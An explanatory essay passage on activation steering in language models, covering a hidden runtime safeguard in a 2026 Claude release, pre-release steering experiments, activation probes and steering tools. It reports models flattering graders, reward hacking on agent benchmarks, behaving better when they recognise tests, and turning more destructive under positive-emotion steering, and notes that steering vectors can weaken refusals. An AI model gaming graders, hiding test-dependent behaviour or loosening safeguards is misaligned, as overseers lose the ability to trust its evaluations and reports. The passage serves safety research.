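The best-known public use of steering was Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic opened to the public for 24 hours in May 2024. It was a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which researchers had turned up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The demonstration showed that a company could run a steered commercial model for the public, but the steering was too strong for a product, since the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject.

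Two years later, Anthropic came much closer to making steering a regular part of a product. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a safeguard meant to make the model less useful to people building rival frontier models. The original system card, quoted at length by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, said the safeguard would work through "methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". Users would not be told when it was active. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

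The secrecy caused an outcry. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics worried that academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model properly because they would not know whether they were testing the full version. Anthropic gave way the next evening and said flagged requests would now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company called its choice of invisible safeguards the wrong trade-off. It said it had chosen them because it could target them more narrowly and ship them quickly with few false alarms. Visible safeguards have to be more robust because they invite people to probe them.

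Of the cases major developers have described, this episode is the closest to steering in a released frontier model, but it is not a clear case of steering used as a correction. The safeguard was meant to limit an ability for certain requests, not to repair a fault in the model. The card also listed steering vectors as one of several possible methods without saying which of them Anthropic had enabled. The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, says only that the first safeguards "involved runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

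The revised card adds that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what Anthropic describes as apparent distress in the model. The deployed version did not increase the signs of distress. Anthropic doesn't say which method the prototypes used, so the failures can't be attributed to steering in particular.

The complaint about secrecy would also apply to steering used as a correction. Outsiders could read OpenAI's prompt edit of April 2025, but a steering vector contains no text to extract. Users and researchers would have to rely on the provider to tell them that a vector was in use, what it was for and when it changed.

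### Steering as a tool for studying models before release

Anthropic regularly uses steering in its pre-release tests to find out what causes a behaviour. One experiment, related to sycophancy, was on Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. During training, the model often represented internally that something was grading its work. Anthropic built vectors for this grader awareness from contrasting sentences, such as one about writing code in a style that exploits an automated judge. It then steered against these vectors at every layer, weakly enough to leave output quality almost unchanged.

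The researchers counted three habits in the model's messages about its coding work: flagging minor decisions as judgement calls, pointing out its own good conduct, and saying that it had followed the user's instructions. All three became less common. The model's reward for its behaviour in training also fell, which suggests that training had encouraged these habits. They resemble flattery directed at a grader instead of a user.

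This is some of the best evidence that steering can reduce such behaviour in a frontier model, since nearly all the other results come from much smaller ones. But it covers only coding tasks chosen because they were easy to exploit, and Anthropic did not measure other effects. The company also reduced these habits by rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use, even though this barely reduced grader awareness. So grader awareness is only part of the cause, and a provider can also change the habits without steering.

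Mythos 5 often recognises that it is being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. In a second experiment, Anthropic used three vectors to suppress the model's internal signs of this awareness and reran its behavioural tests. Several kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common. To check whether steering in any direction would have the same effect, Anthropic used five control vectors made from neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving.

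Steering can also have effects that a vector's name doesn't suggest. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic tried similar vectors, made from stories about characters who feel a particular emotion, on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. Steering towards positive emotions made that model take more destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones made it take fewer, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. An engineer who steered a coding agent slightly towards cheerfulness to make it more pleasant could therefore have made it more destructive.

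OpenAI uses steering in a similar way. In work on its alignment blog, it compared aligned and misaligned replies and picked the 100 SAE features that contributed most to the difference. Many related to themes such as outrage, fraud or hypocrisy. The researchers then turned single features down in a misaligned model, or up in a normal one, to see which caused the misbehaviour. A developer who learns the cause this way can fix the training without deploying the steering vector.

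### Reading activations and changing them

An engineer can also use a steering direction as a probe, to measure an activation's component along that direction without changing the activation. On Qwen 3 32B, this takes about 10,000 operations per token, which is negligible, as it is for steering.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, 2026) reports reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts by three leading open-weight models on three agent benchmarks. Reward hacking means earning a high score by a shortcut, such as copying a remembered solution, without doing the task as intended. Goodfire took a difference-in-means direction from simple synthetic code examples and found that it accompanied the cheating. Probes built on this signal caught cases that a language model reading the written reasoning had missed. Goodfire proposes using the signal to pause a training run when cheating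 appears and to fix the tasks that encourage it. It doesn't propose subtracting the direction from a deployed model.

Probes that read a model's activations are already used in production. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that probes for detecting misuse run in versions of Gemini that the public uses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, lists linear probes as a common way to detect harmful use. For shaping behaviour, its summary of common measures lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not steering.

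Interest in probes is growing as more of models' reasoning happens outside their written output. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, including monitoring activations for misbehaviour not mentioned in the model's output and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

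As of early December 2026, no major developer is publicly known to use steering as a standing correction in a released model. Companies don't describe everything they run, so one may be doing this without having disclosed it. The wording of the first Fable 5 card suggests that Anthropic, at least, considered steering ready for some live traffic.

The difference in adoption is understandable. When a probe raises a false alarm, the provider can send the conversation to a second check before acting, whereas a steering error has already changed the reply. A provider can also test a new probe on live traffic for weeks without users noticing, and count its errors before relying on it.

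### Who can steer a model

Anyone who runs a model's weights can steer it, and free software has made this fairly easy. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, has supported steering since 2024 under the name "control vectors". The user supplies a file of vectors, a strength and a range of layers when starting the program, which suits a fixed correction better than one that switches on only for certain requests.

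Companies that serve many users at once often run vLLM, which processes requests in large batches. EasySteer, a research extension of vLLM, adds steering at chosen layers and tokens. IBM has released the code for Lee and colleagues' conditional steering and a broader toolkit, AI Steerability 360, that lets an engineer prompt a model, change its weights, steer its activations and control its output through one interface. These tools make steering practical for a company that hosts an open-weight model, but they don't show how many companies use it.

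Customers of closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 can write a system prompt, and some providers let them fine-tune certain models. But they can't apply a steering vector themselves, because it has to act on activations inside the provider's servers. A business whose customer-service bot flatters people can't use steering to stop the flattery unless the provider offers a control for it.

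A provider could offer such a control. In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an interface that let customers turn SAE features up and down in open-weight Llama models. By September 2026, Ember no longer appeared in the menu on Goodfire's website, and the product the company advertised was Silico, with versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. It is unclear whether existing customers kept their access to Ember or whether Silico includes steering.

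The companies behind the strongest models have reason to be cautious about selling such controls, because vectors for harmless traits can weaken a model's refusals. A customer could therefore loosen the safeguards by accident or on purpose. The provider could instead offer a short list of vectors that it has tested at fixed strengths, alone and in combination.

Developers of open-weight models can publish a corrective vector alongside the weights, but they can't make anybody apply it. They could add a constant vector to the biases before release so that every new download includes the correction, but copies people have already downloaded would keep the fault. Only a developer that also runs the service can quickly switch a correction on or off for everyone.
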